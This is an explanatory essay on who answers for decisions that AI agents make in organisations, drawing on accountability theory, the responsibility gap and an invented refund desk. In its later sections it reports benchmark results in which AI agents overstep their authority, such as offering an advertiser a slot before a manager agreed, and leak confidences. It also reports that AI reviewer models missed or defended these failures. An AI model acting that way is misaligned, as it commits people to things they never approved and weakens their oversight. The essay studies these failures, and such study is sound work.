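# Accountability and responsibility for decisions made by AI agents in organisations

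## What accountability means and where AI agents strain it

Every organisation has to settle who must explain its decisions, who may question those explanations, and what happens if an explanation is poor. This is harder when the organisation hands decisions to an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or changing records, rather than only producing text for a person to read. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes such agents as long-running systems that remember past interactions and adapt their behaviour over time.

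Suppose a manufacturer puts an agent in charge of incoming invoices. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note. It then pays the invoice, or withholds payment and writes to the supplier to say why. (A chatbot that drafted the same letter for a clerk to check and send would not count as an agent here.) One week the agent withholds a small supplier's payment because it wrongly identifies the invoice as a duplicate of last month's, when the manufacturer had ordered the same parts twice. The supplier cannot pay its staff on Friday, and its owner calls to ask who decided to withhold the payment.

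*AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on IBM's website, quotes a 1979 IBM training manual: a computer "can never be held accountable", and therefore it "must never make a management decision". This conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Organisations routinely separate the two. Ministers, for example, answer to parliament for decisions that civil servants took. Whether a company can do the same for decisions made by software depends on what answering involves.

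### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" is often considered vague. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. The most useful narrow definition comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which is about European government, but the definition fits a company just as well. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever is entitled to an account. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

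The invoice case involves several such relationships. The manufacturer answers to the supplier, who will judge it by the contract. The accounts manager answers to the finance director, who may care more about how many false duplicates the agent flags in a month. An auditor will want to know whether payments match the records. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Forums ask for different information and apply different standards, so one can accept conduct that another rejects.

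Under Bovens's definition, publishing the agent's logs makes its work transparent, but there is no accountability until a particular forum examines them and can demand a justification. A spending limit is not accountability either, because it controls the agent in advance without anyone having to explain anything. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, even if none are imposed, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and they need not be punishments. Cranefield and Oren list remedies that a forum may want more than punishment: correcting the error, compensating the person harmed, and changing the process so that the error does not recur.

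For now the actor will nearly always be a person or an organisation, although an AI agent can supply information and respond to questions. Cranefield and Oren would like software agents to take part in accountability themselves. They expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it must answer for, so as to avoid sanctions. This assumes there is a sanction that matters to the agent. Proposals to give AI some form of legal personhood are also meant to provide one.

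Large organisations had trouble establishing which person should answer for a decision long before AI, because many people contribute to a decision and an outsider struggles to work out who did what. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to cope with this problem of many hands. It can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member it can catch, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. He finds the individual approach the most morally adequate, but it is also the one an AI agent makes most difficult. Someone at the developer, the firm that built the agent, trained it to spot duplicates. At the manufacturer, which is the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work), one person chose the product and another gave it permission to stop payments. None of them saw the supplier's invoice. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed,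 warns that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability".

### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsibility" is a wider word than "accountability", and arguments about AI go wrong when they switch from one of its senses to another. The agent is responsible for the missed payment in the sense that it caused it. The accounts manager is responsible in the sense of having a duty, since it is her job to see that suppliers are paid. The manufacturer may be responsible in the sense of owing compensation under legal liability, which can arise even where nobody did anything wrong. It is much less obvious who is responsible in the sense of deserving blame.

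Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, set out three conditions for blame that they find are widely accepted. The person blamed must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. She must have performed the action or caused the outcome. She must also have known, or been in a position where she should have known, that it was wrong or would have unacceptable consequences. Even when all three conditions are met, an excuse such as coercion can defeat the blame.

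Accountability differs from all four senses. The accounts manager can owe the supplier an explanation for a decision that she did not make and does not deserve blame for. Often people find out that she is not to blame only when she explains the decision.

### Formal and real authority

A natural precaution is to have a person approve whatever the agent proposes. How much this achieves depends on whether that person has real authority as well as formal authority. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board they can barely influence. The board may defer to executives, who often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

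Their model shows why this happens even when everybody behaves sensibly. A superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look identical at first, and for each of them at least one project would be very bad. Both can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth on average *αB* to her, where *α* (above 0 and at most 1) measures how far their interests agree. She could overrule him, but she would be choosing blind and might land on the very bad project. So she approves. Her expected payoff is

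*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − the cost of her own investigation.

If a manager learns enough to judge one proposal in ten (*E* = 0.1) and her subordinate learns enough to judge nine in ten (*e* = 0.9), the subordinate's choice goes through in 81% of cases and the manager makes her own choice in 10%. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The manager has all of the formal authority but very little real authority. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency shift real authority further towards the subordinate.

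They had human subordinates in mind, and much of their paper concerns how delegation motivates people to show initiative, which has no obvious counterpart in software. The part about information applies easily to AI agents. An agent that has processed every purchase order and delivery note has more information than a manager with two hundred approvals waiting. For an agent, *α* stands for how well its working objective matches the company's interests, and the manager may have only a rough idea of its value. The theory gives a reason to expect rubber-stamping but doesn't measure how common it is. Still, it means that a signature on a decision is weak evidence that the signatory controlled it.

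### The responsibility gap

If the people around a machine do not control what it does, perhaps none of them deserves blame for it. The best-known version of this argument is in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). With an ordinary machine, he says, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user. A user who burns down her house with a normal candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault. Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own parameters since installation, in ways nobody could predict. There was no faulty part either. The system learns by trial and error, so some errors are inherent in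 its design.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) considers who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon deliberately bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and in any case they could not foresee what it would learn. The commanding officer sent it out but did not choose the target. Blaming the weapon itself would make sense only if it could be punished, which requires the ability to suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them but have too little moral understanding to be blamed themselves.

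Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over what produced it and enough knowledge of the relevant facts.
2. Nobody has enough control or foresight over the particular act of a learning machine.
3. The machine is not a fit object of blame.
4. So when such an act does harm, nobody deserves blame for it.

Sparrow holds that somebody must be able to answer for every death in war, and concludes that armies should not deploy these weapons. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society will not give up learning machines, so morality and law will have to adapt. He also rejects the idea of having an expert check each result. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. He points out that if a pathologist were there to check every case, nobody would need the machine.

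This fits an invoice agent less well than it first appears. Many agents built on language models keep the same trained parameters from one release to the next, so they do not rewrite themselves in use as the lift does, although they may store notes and act on them later. Their makers still cannot read the parameters as they would a rule book, so they remain poor at foreseeing what the agents will do. The larger difficulty is that Sparrow's case for not holding the officer responsible requires a machine that really makes choices of its own. He accepts that if a weapon's autonomy means only that people cannot always predict it, using it is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer accepts the risk that a shell will land off target and answers for it.

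Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, deny that any current AI system is like that. Engineers call a system autonomous if it runs without a prompt at each step, whereas philosophers in Kant's tradition use the word for a being that can give itself moral law. Medsker and Virmani think accountability is failing, partly because agents act faster than people can intervene. But when an agent deletes a company's database, they trace the deletion to a person who defined its permissions, another who designed its training and another who authorised its use. On this view, the invoice agent is far more like the artillery shell than the child soldier.

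### Blaming the decision to deploy, or the organisation

The most direct reply to the argument is that deploying an agent is itself an act over which people have full control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare it to drunkenness. A drunk man may lack control over what he does at midnight, but he can deserve blame indirectly because he could have prevented it at eight, when he was still sober. They reject the assumption that blame requires control over the particular harmful act and foresight of it, since control over an earlier decision can be enough. If no one was at fault in an earlier decision either, the harm was an accident for which no one deserves blame, so there is still no gap.

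In her doctoral thesis, Porter traces responsibility to the people who made the earlier decision to delegate, even though they later lost control and knowledge. She holds that they deserve blame if the purpose of delegating did not justify the risk they imposed on others. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) reach a similar conclusion from a theory of rights. They argue that a machine that cannot bear blame has no freedom of action of its own, so it acts on a right that its user has lent it. In the debate about weapons, Wood (2024) says in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* that in almost all cases some human being is plainly responsible for the deployment and its consequences.

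Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought it unfair to punish an officer for acts he could not control. That complaint is strong if the officer is charged with the bombing, but much weaker if he is charged with sending out a weapon nobody had tested. However, blame for a deployment decision can be slight even when the harm is great. If the finance director had tried the agent on a year of old invoices, capped the sums it could withhold and given suppliers a number to call, the missed payroll might be nobody's fault. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept results of this kind and think the real problem is what they call a control gap, in which the machine can cause harm but lacks the responsiveness to moral reasons that ought to guide that power. People have a duty to close that gap, or at least to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

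Another reply is that the argument considers only individual people and the machine, and overlooks the organisation as a candidate for responsibility. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that firms, courts and states are agents in their own right, because social science cannot explain their behaviour without ascribing goals and beliefs to them. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), he defends the view that some organised groups can bear responsibility that does not reduce to that of their members, which may avoid a gap where individual blame falls short. For AI in high-stakes settings, he suggests arrangements that transfer liability for what the system does. Da Silva replies in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* (2022) that such transfers fill a gap only by applying norms of group responsibility that are already independently justified.

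For the supplier, holding the company responsible is probably most useful, since the company has the money and she need not find out who configured what. But this does little to settle who is responsible inside the company. The reply from deployment is more useful there, because it identifies a decision that particular people can make well or badly, and whose reasons they can write down.

Even if both replies succeed, they address only blame. The supplier asked for an explanation, and the accounts manager may be able to say only that the agent withheld the payment. A company can have somebody to blame and still fail at accountability if nobody in it knows enough to explain the decision.

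### What the clerk supplied

The supplier's call would probably have gone differently if a clerk had been doing the agent's job. The clerk would have hesitated to stop a small firm's payment, knowing that she would have to take the call and perhaps explain herself to her manager. This is judgement shaped by consequence, the care people take in a decision because they stand to gain or lose by the result. During the call, she could also have looked up the second order, then released the payment that afternoon. This is local correction, which means noticing and repairing an error, or making an exception, where the problem appears.

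When another repeat order came in the following spring, she would have remembered the trouble and known why the duplicate check needed changing. This is long-term ownership, which means staying answerable for a decision, remembering its reasons and revising it as circumstances change. Human organisations are often bad at this. Bovens observes that people leave before anyone can tell whether their ideas worked, and that what remains is a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

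## Listing what workers contribute beyond their instructions

The clerk who used to handle the invoices did several useful things that were not in her job description. These were informal capacities, which are contributions from workers that the organisation relies on but has not written down. A manager who automates a role from its job description will lose these capacities without knowing it, and will probably find out from a customer. It makes sense to list them while the workers are still there to ask.

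Take an invented example. A retailer of household goods has a refund desk that receives 20,000 requests a month, averaging £40 each, so its clerks decide what happens to £800,000 a month. There are 25 clerks, and each handles about 40 requests a day. The written policy fills two pages. Customers can have their money back within 30 days if they have a receipt and the item is unused or faulty, and the refund goes to the card that paid. The retailer wants to hand this work to an AI agent. (Everything about the desk in what follows is invented too.)

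### Four ways to find informal capacities

The retailer can begin by comparing the two pages with what the clerks do. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, call the written version work-as-imagined and the real version work-as-done. They write about hospitals, where a guideline on headache or asthma can run to fifty pages. An emergency doctor who read it all for every such patient would have almost no time left for treatment. They argue that work usually goes right because people adjust it to conditions, and that the same adjustments also produce the failures. They expect less adjustment in well-engineered settings such as manufacturing, so the list for a very regular job may be short.

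Hollnagel and his co-authors describe everyday adjustments in terms that are easy to turn into interview questions. What do the clerks do to create the conditions they need? How do they manage when they lack time or information? What do they avoid because it has caused trouble before? At the refund desk, the computer system crashes most Monday mornings, and the clerks take details on paper until it recovers. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, warns against taking the written version of the work as correct, because people then tend to notice departures from it in only one direction, so a manager may spot every step the clerks skip but miss the ones they have added.

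Another method is to ask what would stop if everyone worked strictly to rule. Trade unions use working to rule as industrial action, and it hurts employers because they depend on more than obedience. Some public health systems have over 2,000 policies, and Hollnagel and colleagues think that making staff apply them all continuously would shut such a system down.

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) explains how organisations come to depend on staff who do not follow all the rules. He studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens. Their rules are often so numerous and contradictory that staff can only apply them selectively. A police officer, for example, could not make an arrest for every offence she sees in a day. To get through their work, staff develop shortcuts that go against agency policy but keep the agency running.

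Lipsky gives several reasons why managers cannot remove this discretion. Some situations are too complicated for a set of programmed instructions. The public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Discretion also helps workers and clients accept the system, because it supports the workers' self-respect and lets clients believe that the person in front of them can help. Language models weaken the argument from complexity, since developers no longer need to write a rule for every situation. They weaken the argument about acceptance much less, because acceptance depends on how people regard whoever is deciding.

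The retailer asks its refund clerks what would no longer get done if an agent handled refunds. One clerk recalls taking back her second kettle with a scorched base last autumn and mentioning it to the clerk beside her, who had seen one too. She called the warehouse, which stopped shipping that batch, although the policy didn't tell her to call. An agent that followed the policy perfectly would have paid all three refunds, and the retailer would have kept selling kettles that were a fire hazard.

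The retailer can also read the record of exceptions. Lipsky gives an example from American veterans' hospitals, which at one time could not treat outpatients but could give tests and other care to veterans they expected to admit soon. Doctors put many patients in this category, but the hospitals then admitted very few of them. When the rules changed to allow outpatient treatment, one hospital's new programme took in 148 patients in five months, including 51 who moved directly from the old category. The number in that category fell from 122 to 73. The doctors seem to have been using the exception to provide care they thought their patients needed. Anyone who had compared the stated reason for each exception with what happened next could have seen this years earlier.

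At the refund desk, 1,000 of last month's 20,000 decisions departed from the policy, worth £40,000 at the average value. Most were late returns, but in 600 cases the clerk's only explanation was the word "goodwill". The kettle refunds are not among the exceptions because each one complied with the policy.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gives a reason to expect gaps like these. Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine is standing idle this week. Hayek was arguing against central planning of whole economies, and he thought such knowledge could not reach a planner as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that may matter for the decision. Planners would therefore have to leave some decisions to the "man on the spot". An AI agent is in a better position than Hayek's planner because it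 can read each request separately instead of a monthly total, but it still cannot read what nobody recorded.

The remaining method is shadowing, which means sitting beside the clerks and watching them work. Hollnagel and his co-authors advise managers to leave their desks and to favour studying frequent events over severe ones, because small adjustments happen every day and are easier to understand. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Cook calls practitioners the adaptable element of a complex system. They produce its output and also defend it against failure, but in quiet periods outsiders tend to notice only the production. An observer can look for the defensive work, which includes detecting changes early, preparing ways to retreat from a fault, and moving scarce resources to where demand will be high. Cook lists short propositions without measurements, so his treatise is a better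 guide to what an observer might see than to how often.

The observer at the refund desk hears a man ask to return a coat that his wife bought 47 days ago. She has since died, and the bank has closed the card she paid with. The clerk approves the refund but is unsure where to send the money. A colleague who has worked there for eleven years explains that the rule about refunding to the original card dates from a fraud in which people bought goods with stolen cards and had the refunds paid elsewhere. The clerk therefore checks that the man lives at his wife's address and pays him by bank transfer. The records will show only a late return with a note saying "goodwill".

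### Sorting the capacities by what they rest on

Before it can act on the list, the retailer needs to know what each capacity depends on, which may be skill or information, authority, having something to lose, or staying in the same role.

A capacity rests on skill or information if a competent stranger could supply it after being trained and given the same facts. Noticing the faulty kettles is one example. If three faulty kettles are distributed at random among 25 clerks, the chance that no clerk sees more than one is about 88% (24/25 × 23/25). The clerks found the fault partly by luck and partly because two of them were talking. An agent that compares all 20,000 requests could find it more reliably. Some skills are harder to transfer because experienced workers cannot put them into words, so others have to infer them from examples. But language models also learn from examples, so they may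 be able to acquire these skills too.

Authority is separate from skill. An agent might recognise a bereavement from a customer's message as well as any clerk, and its software might be able to release the money, but it would still need the decision right, which is the recognised authority to make a given decision, promise or disclosure. Someone who already holds the right to waive the 30-day limit has to decide whether the agent may waive it, and up to what sum. Engineers can then build that decision into the software.

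Other capacities depend on the worker having something to lose. A clerk who suspects a customer of fraud checks the evidence twice before saying so, because a false accusation could bring a complaint with her name on it. One test is whether she would take the same care if nobody could trace the decision to her. A developer can instruct an agent to check twice and penalise false accusations during training, which may well make it careful, but the agent still has no salary or reputation to lose. If the retailer relies on somebody being worse off after a bad decision, it has to choose a person.

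The retailer can test whether a capacity depends on people staying in place by asking whether it would survive if the whole desk changed staff every month. The memory of the old fraud would not. The retailer can preserve the information by writing down the reason for the card rule where the agent will find it, but somebody must still be around to notice when the reason no longer applies and change the rule. The agent may also change. Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, points out that a deployer using an outside company's model is exposed to silent changes in the model's behaviour.

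Many capacities rest on more than one of these, as the refund for the coat does. It is best to split such an entry until each part rests on a single thing. Part of the refund desk's list might then look like this:

| What the clerk does | What it rests on | What the retailer can build | What it must assign to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connects three scorched kettles | Information | A search for repeated faults across all requests | – |
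| Has the warehouse stop shipping them | Authority | An alert to the warehouse | The right to withdraw a product |
| Recognises that a late return follows a death | Skill | Tests on past messages from bereaved customers | – |
| Waives the 30-day limit | Authority | A cap on what the agent may approve | The right to grant exceptions and set the cap |
| Checks twice before alleging fraud | Something to lose | A required check of the evidence | The consequences of a false accusation |
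| Knows why refunds go to the original card | Staying in place | A record of the reason | The duty to review the rule |

The sorting predicts what engineers can build because skill and information affect only the quality of the decision. If an agent has the same facts and decides equally well, the retailer loses nothing by replacing the worker's skill and information. The other three contributions depend on relations with other people. A decision right exists because others recognise it. A loss requires somebody who can impose it and somebody who minds it. Staying in place matters because people need to find the same person later and ask her what she was thinking. A more capable model will make better decisions, but greater capability does not create these relations. A trial at the desk could still show that the retailer has put an entry in the wrong group.

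*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions, but to explain what makes a task difficult inside an organisation. It treats information, authority, timing and incentives as separate features of the setting. In one example, a human resources employee has to determine the service dates of some staff after a merger. The underlying task may be trivial, but the facts are spread among a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, and some of them are confidential. The paper applies the term "incentives" to AI agents more readily than the sorting above does. It counts an agent's assigned objectives and evaluation criteria as incentives, and adds that this does not presuppose human motivation. That seems right for predicting how an agent will behave, but it doesn't settle who bears the loss when a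 customer is wronged.

Their results are a reason to be careful with vendors' test scores. They examined 522 prominent AI benchmarks, standard tests for scoring models, and had a language model label each one, supporting every positive label with a quotation from the benchmark's paper. Only 118 (23%) were described in their papers as including any of six organisational features. Where authority appeared, it was usually as a written policy, and work with colleagues was almost absent. Coverage is improving, since 33% of the benchmarks published in 2026 included at least one feature. Even so, the retailer can usually learn from a high score how well an agent performs a well-specified task, but very little about the rest of the list.

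### Agents in human job titles

One response would be to fill the remaining roles with more agents. The retailer could have one agent decide refunds, another review them and a "manager" agent approve the exceptions. Liu (2026) argues in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* that such groups, like human organisations, divide work, coordinate it, follow routines and produce results that no single member produced. But human organisations also rest on motivation, trust, employment and moral accountability, whereas groups of agents rest on prompts, stored memory, tools and permissions. A reviewer agent reviews because its instructions and permissions make it do so, and it has no professional standing to protect.

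Liu supports this with a simulation of 8,000 tasks, each run under seven arrangements. Compared with a single agent, a committee of debating agents was 24 percentage points less likely to succeed, and a hierarchy with a manager was about 12 points less likely. Agents that worked from a shared memory did about 19 points better. In Liu's account, the human-style arrangements lost information whenever one agent summarised its work for the next. The results of such a simulation depend heavily on how much harm the researcher assumes these handovers do. Liu also ran real tasks on commercial models, 12 for each of four arrangements, and found only small differences in quality. The single agent averaged 92 out of 100 and the shared-memory group 94, though the group had much higher coordination overhead. The models were small and well behind the strongest available in late 2026.

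Liu assumes, plausibly, that agent groups lack a social basis, but neither experiment measured trust or accountability. If the assumption holds, a manager agent at the refund desk might usefully catch errors, but the table's entries under "authority" and "something to lose" would still need a person. Spinellis goes further and judges, without offering data, that an agent is often unlikely to hesitate, object, report an ethical concern or notice that a formally correct instruction makes no sense for the organisation. He does not oppose delegating to agents, and thinks much of the resistance to it is a moral panic.

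### The costs of human discretion

The examples so far have been favourable: the clerks spotted a dangerous product and were kind to a widower. But the same discretion also allows inconsistency, favouritism and concealment, and a fair inventory has to include those.

The best evidence concerns inconsistency. In *Noise*, Sibony, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree. An organisation can measure it by having several people judge the same case independently, then dividing the difference between any two answers by their average. If one underwriter quotes £760 for a policy and another quotes £1,340, the difference is £580 and the average is £1,050, so the quotes differ by about 55%.

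That was the median difference between underwriters when two of the book's three authors ran such a test at an insurance company, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). Claims adjusters, whose job is closer to that of a refund clerk, differed by 43% on identical claims. When the authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%. Sibony and Sunstein also describe a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two judges chosen at random differed by three and a half years.

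Everyone had the same file, so defenders of discretion can't explain these results by saying that good clerks respond to the details of each case. Some of the variation arises because some people are more lenient overall, and some because the same person is tired one day and rested the next. Sibony and Sunstein think the largest source is often that people differ in which cases move them. For example, one refund clerk is more sympathetic to new parents and another to pensioners. A test on identical files is strong evidence that people use the same information inconsistently, but it can't measure the value of what a clerk knows that isn't in the file, such as the second kettle on the next desk.

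The retailer could run this test in an afternoon. Suppose all 25 clerks judge the request about the coat from a written summary, and 15 approve it while 10 refuse. Of the 300 possible pairs of clerks, 150 disagree. Whether the widower gets his money then depends largely on which clerk takes his call. Only about 1,000 requests a month are such exceptions, so the disagreement may affect a small part of the £800,000. But these are the cases in which customers most need a sensible decision.

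An agent may be more consistent. Sibony and Sunstein describe algorithms as free of noise, since the same inputs should produce the same outputs. This is less true of agents built on language models, which usually involve some randomness and can decide the same case differently each time, so the retailer should run the test on the agent as well. A consistent agent can also make systematic errors, repeating a mistake in every case of the same kind, whereas twenty-five inconsistent clerks are unlikely all to make the same mistake. If the agent misreads the policy in a way that affects one request in fifty, it will wrongly refuse 400 customers and withhold £16,000 in a month.

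The evidence on favouritism comes mostly from case studies. Lipsky admits that front-line staff at their worst fall back on favouritism and stereotyping. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted rules that took the choice of housing project away from its staff, to integrate the projects racially. According to Lipsky, staff used existing regulations to get around this reform, which limited their discretion. The veterans' doctors had used much the same technique to help their patients. Lipsky also remarks that police supervisors may overlook some brutality because they think officers would otherwise be unwilling to risk assault. By the definition above, that tolerance is an informal capacity, since the organisation relies on it and has not written it down, though nobody should want to reproduce it.

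Concealment can do even more damage. Spinellis recalls Nick Leeson, the trader whose hidden losses brought down Barings Bank in 1995. Leeson effectively controlled both the trading and the office that processed it, and nobody was clearly responsible for supervising him. Because he had plenty to lose, he had reason to hide his losses as well as to avoid them. When an organisation relies on personal consequences to shape a worker's judgement, somebody else therefore needs to be able to see the results.

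Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, objects that Dariusz Jemielniak compares AI with an idealised account of human judgement. Jemielniak argues that AI erodes an organisation's rationality, in part because it cannot step back and ask whether people have framed the problem correctly. Przegalinska accepts that current systems have this limitation, but says that many human decision-makers have it too. Organisations often correct an error without questioning the norm behind it, and she cites research on how NASA's routines suppressed warnings before the Challenger disaster. She thinks the better comparison is between people working with software and people working alone, and she finds the evidence on that mixed. She agrees with Jemielniak that software can pursue a poor substitute for the real goal and that people defer to it too readily. Her reply contains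 no new data, but her demand that AI and people be judged by the same standard is reasonable.

For the retailer, it means comparing the agent with how all 25 clerks actually decide, rather than with the policy or the clerk who noticed the kettles. It also means deciding whether to keep each capacity before working out how to replace it. The retailer could make bereavement a written ground for a late refund, which would help the customers whom 10 of the 25 clerks would have turned away. It can drop a clerk's habit of waiving the rules for regulars she likes when it replaces the old system.

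This works only if the clerks disclose their exceptions. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that many organisations have information about their noise but do not want to look at it, partly because it makes people look bad. The clerks have the same reason to stay quiet, and a stronger one if they think they will lose their jobs because of the list. Before the first interview, the retailer would probably have to promise not to discipline anyone for an ordinary exception they describe. It should also tell the clerks honestly what will happen to their jobs.

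## Setting which decisions the agent may take

The retailer's list shows which of the clerks' contributions depend on authority. The retailer must next settle which decisions the agent may take on its own. Giving the agent the easy decisions and leaving the hard ones to people is too simple, because a decision can be hard in two ways, and agents handle one much better than the other.

In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres and colleagues define technical difficulty as how hard a task is for someone who already has the objective, the inputs and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty arises when success depends on other people, perhaps because they hold the information or have the right to decide. A task can have either without the other. Solving a complex engineering problem from a complete specification has only technical difficulty. Designing a clinical trial for a new drug has both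 kinds, because it takes advanced knowledge and other people's approval.

When choosing which decisions to give an agent, a manager needs to consider whose permission each one requires as well as how technically difficult it is. At a refund desk, calculating the refund on three items bought with a discount voucher takes some arithmetic but nobody's permission. Promising a customer a replacement by Friday is easy, but the warehouse has to agree first. A manager who considers only technical difficulty would let the agent make that promise before letting it calculate refunds.

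### A working day among simulated colleagues

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that is hard mainly for organisational reasons. In each of 100 simulated working days, covering 60 occupations, an agent did one job at a company and had email, chat, a calendar and files. Other language models played the 482 colleagues, who had their own roles, authority and goals. The agent was given no explicit task and worked from what was in its inbox or came from colleagues. Each of its turns used 30 seconds of simulated time, so it could miss a deadline.

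The days had 566 checks in total. A check is something the agent must do, such as answering a customer in time, or must not do, such as approving something that belongs to someone else. Each check cites a place in the simulated company where the agent could have learned what to do. Another language model graded each day, and the agent passed the day only if it passed every check. The researchers tested eleven models, nine of them at both a lower and a higher reasoning effort (roughly, how much the model works through before it acts), for a total of 20 configurations. Each configuration went through each simulated day three times.

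OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest effort did best, passing 68.2% of the days on a single run. Of the 94 days for which it had three graded runs, it passed 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. The lower figure is the relevant one for a company, because a company can't repeat a working day and keep the best result. Devin, a commercial agent from the company Cognition, ran on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and passed 35.0% on a single run and 11.1% every time.

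Most of the failures were organisational. On average, the eleven models passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones. They passed only 61.3% of the organisational checks on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence or raising a colleague's mistake in private. On days with both kinds of check, the three strongest configurations failed 305 runs, and in 79% of those runs they passed every technical check.

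One of the days gives an example of such a failure. The agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show that matters to an advertiser. On all three runs, Astra 6.2 rebuilt the schedule and told everyone who needed to know. On two of them, it also offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed in writing, and the advertiser replied as if the slot were available. In one run, the agent told her when to tune in and had to retract the invitation later that afternoon. The agent failed only one of the day's 12 checks, even though its offer had reached a customer.

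These scores will date quickly. The earliest model tested, which OpenAI released in April 2026, passed 20.3% of the days on a single run. Astra 6.2 came out in November. But agents have improved unevenly. From the three weakest configurations to the three strongest, the rate of leaving work undone fell by a factor of 5.4, the rate of overstepping authority by a factor of 2.4, and the rate of leaking private information by a factor of 1.7.

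### Why more reasoning did little to prevent overreach

Having an agent think for longer may not be enough to make it respect other people's authority. Among the nine models that ran at two levels of effort, failures to do something required fell from 17.9 per 100 checks at the lower level to 12.5 at the higher (a 30% drop), while failures to hold back fell from 27.9 to 25.1 (10%). In the strictest comparison, task by task, the gap between the two improvements narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), so its size is uncertain.

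A likely explanation is that extra effort mainly helps an agent finish its work. At the higher effort, some models took up to 3.8 times as many turns. The largest improvement was in failures such as signing off while messages were still arriving or waiting past a known deadline, which fell from 4.5 to 2.2 per 100 checks. With more effort, an agent that assumes it may offer the advertising slot might think harder about which slot to offer, but it still has no reason to ask whether it is allowed to offer one. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, though another of their experiments supports it.

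Barres and colleagues had five of the models read the transcripts of 446 runs, without seeing the checks, and say whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five each objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. Each model read each run three times, and all 30 readings of the two runs with the unapproved offer approved of the agent's work. In 19 of them, the model described the offer and defended it. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 noted that the sales manager had not yet answered, but wrote of the programming director that "the slot is hers to schedule".

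The models mostly passed over failures because they did not recognise them as problems, not because they were lenient. Of the missed failures that reviewers had considered fair to count, the models recognised only 14% as problems, never mentioned 47%, and described the act but called it right in 39%. The same models can grade well when they know the rules. Given the checks, Astra 6.2 agreed with the benchmark's usual grader on 178 of 180 verdicts. Without them, on other runs, it objected to 69% of the failures and was noticeably worse at spotting those of its own model.

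A company that wants one model to supervise another should therefore give both the supervisor and the agent a written statement of who may take which decisions, and put the agent's copy where it can't be missed. In the television case, the rule was already in the advertiser's contract, which was among the agent's files.

A model's general ability is also a poor guide to whether it will keep a confidence. Across 15 models, scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had a correlation of 0.30 with success on the 36 checks about confidences and 0.87 with success on all the others. Often the agent refused to share something but gave it away in the refusal. A refund agent would do this by telling a customer that it could not discuss the fraud investigation into her account. The finding about confidences rests on few checks, and the grader and human reviewers agreed least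 on these. The gap between the two correlations is also no longer statistically significant without the four models that the researchers used to select the tasks and two successors of those models. Still, the result is a good reason to test confidentiality separately instead of inferring it from a high general score.

### How far to trust the scores

The 50.0% is not an estimate of how often an agent would complete an ordinary day of office work. The researchers kept 100 of the 3,354 tasks that AI coding agents drafted, and at least one of four models had failed each of those 100 at least once, so a typical working day is probably easier. Other features may have inflated the scores. The simulated colleagues may be more patient and cooperative than real ones. In the few cases where human reviewers agreed with each other and overruled the grader on a whole run, the grader had passed the run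 and they would have failed it.

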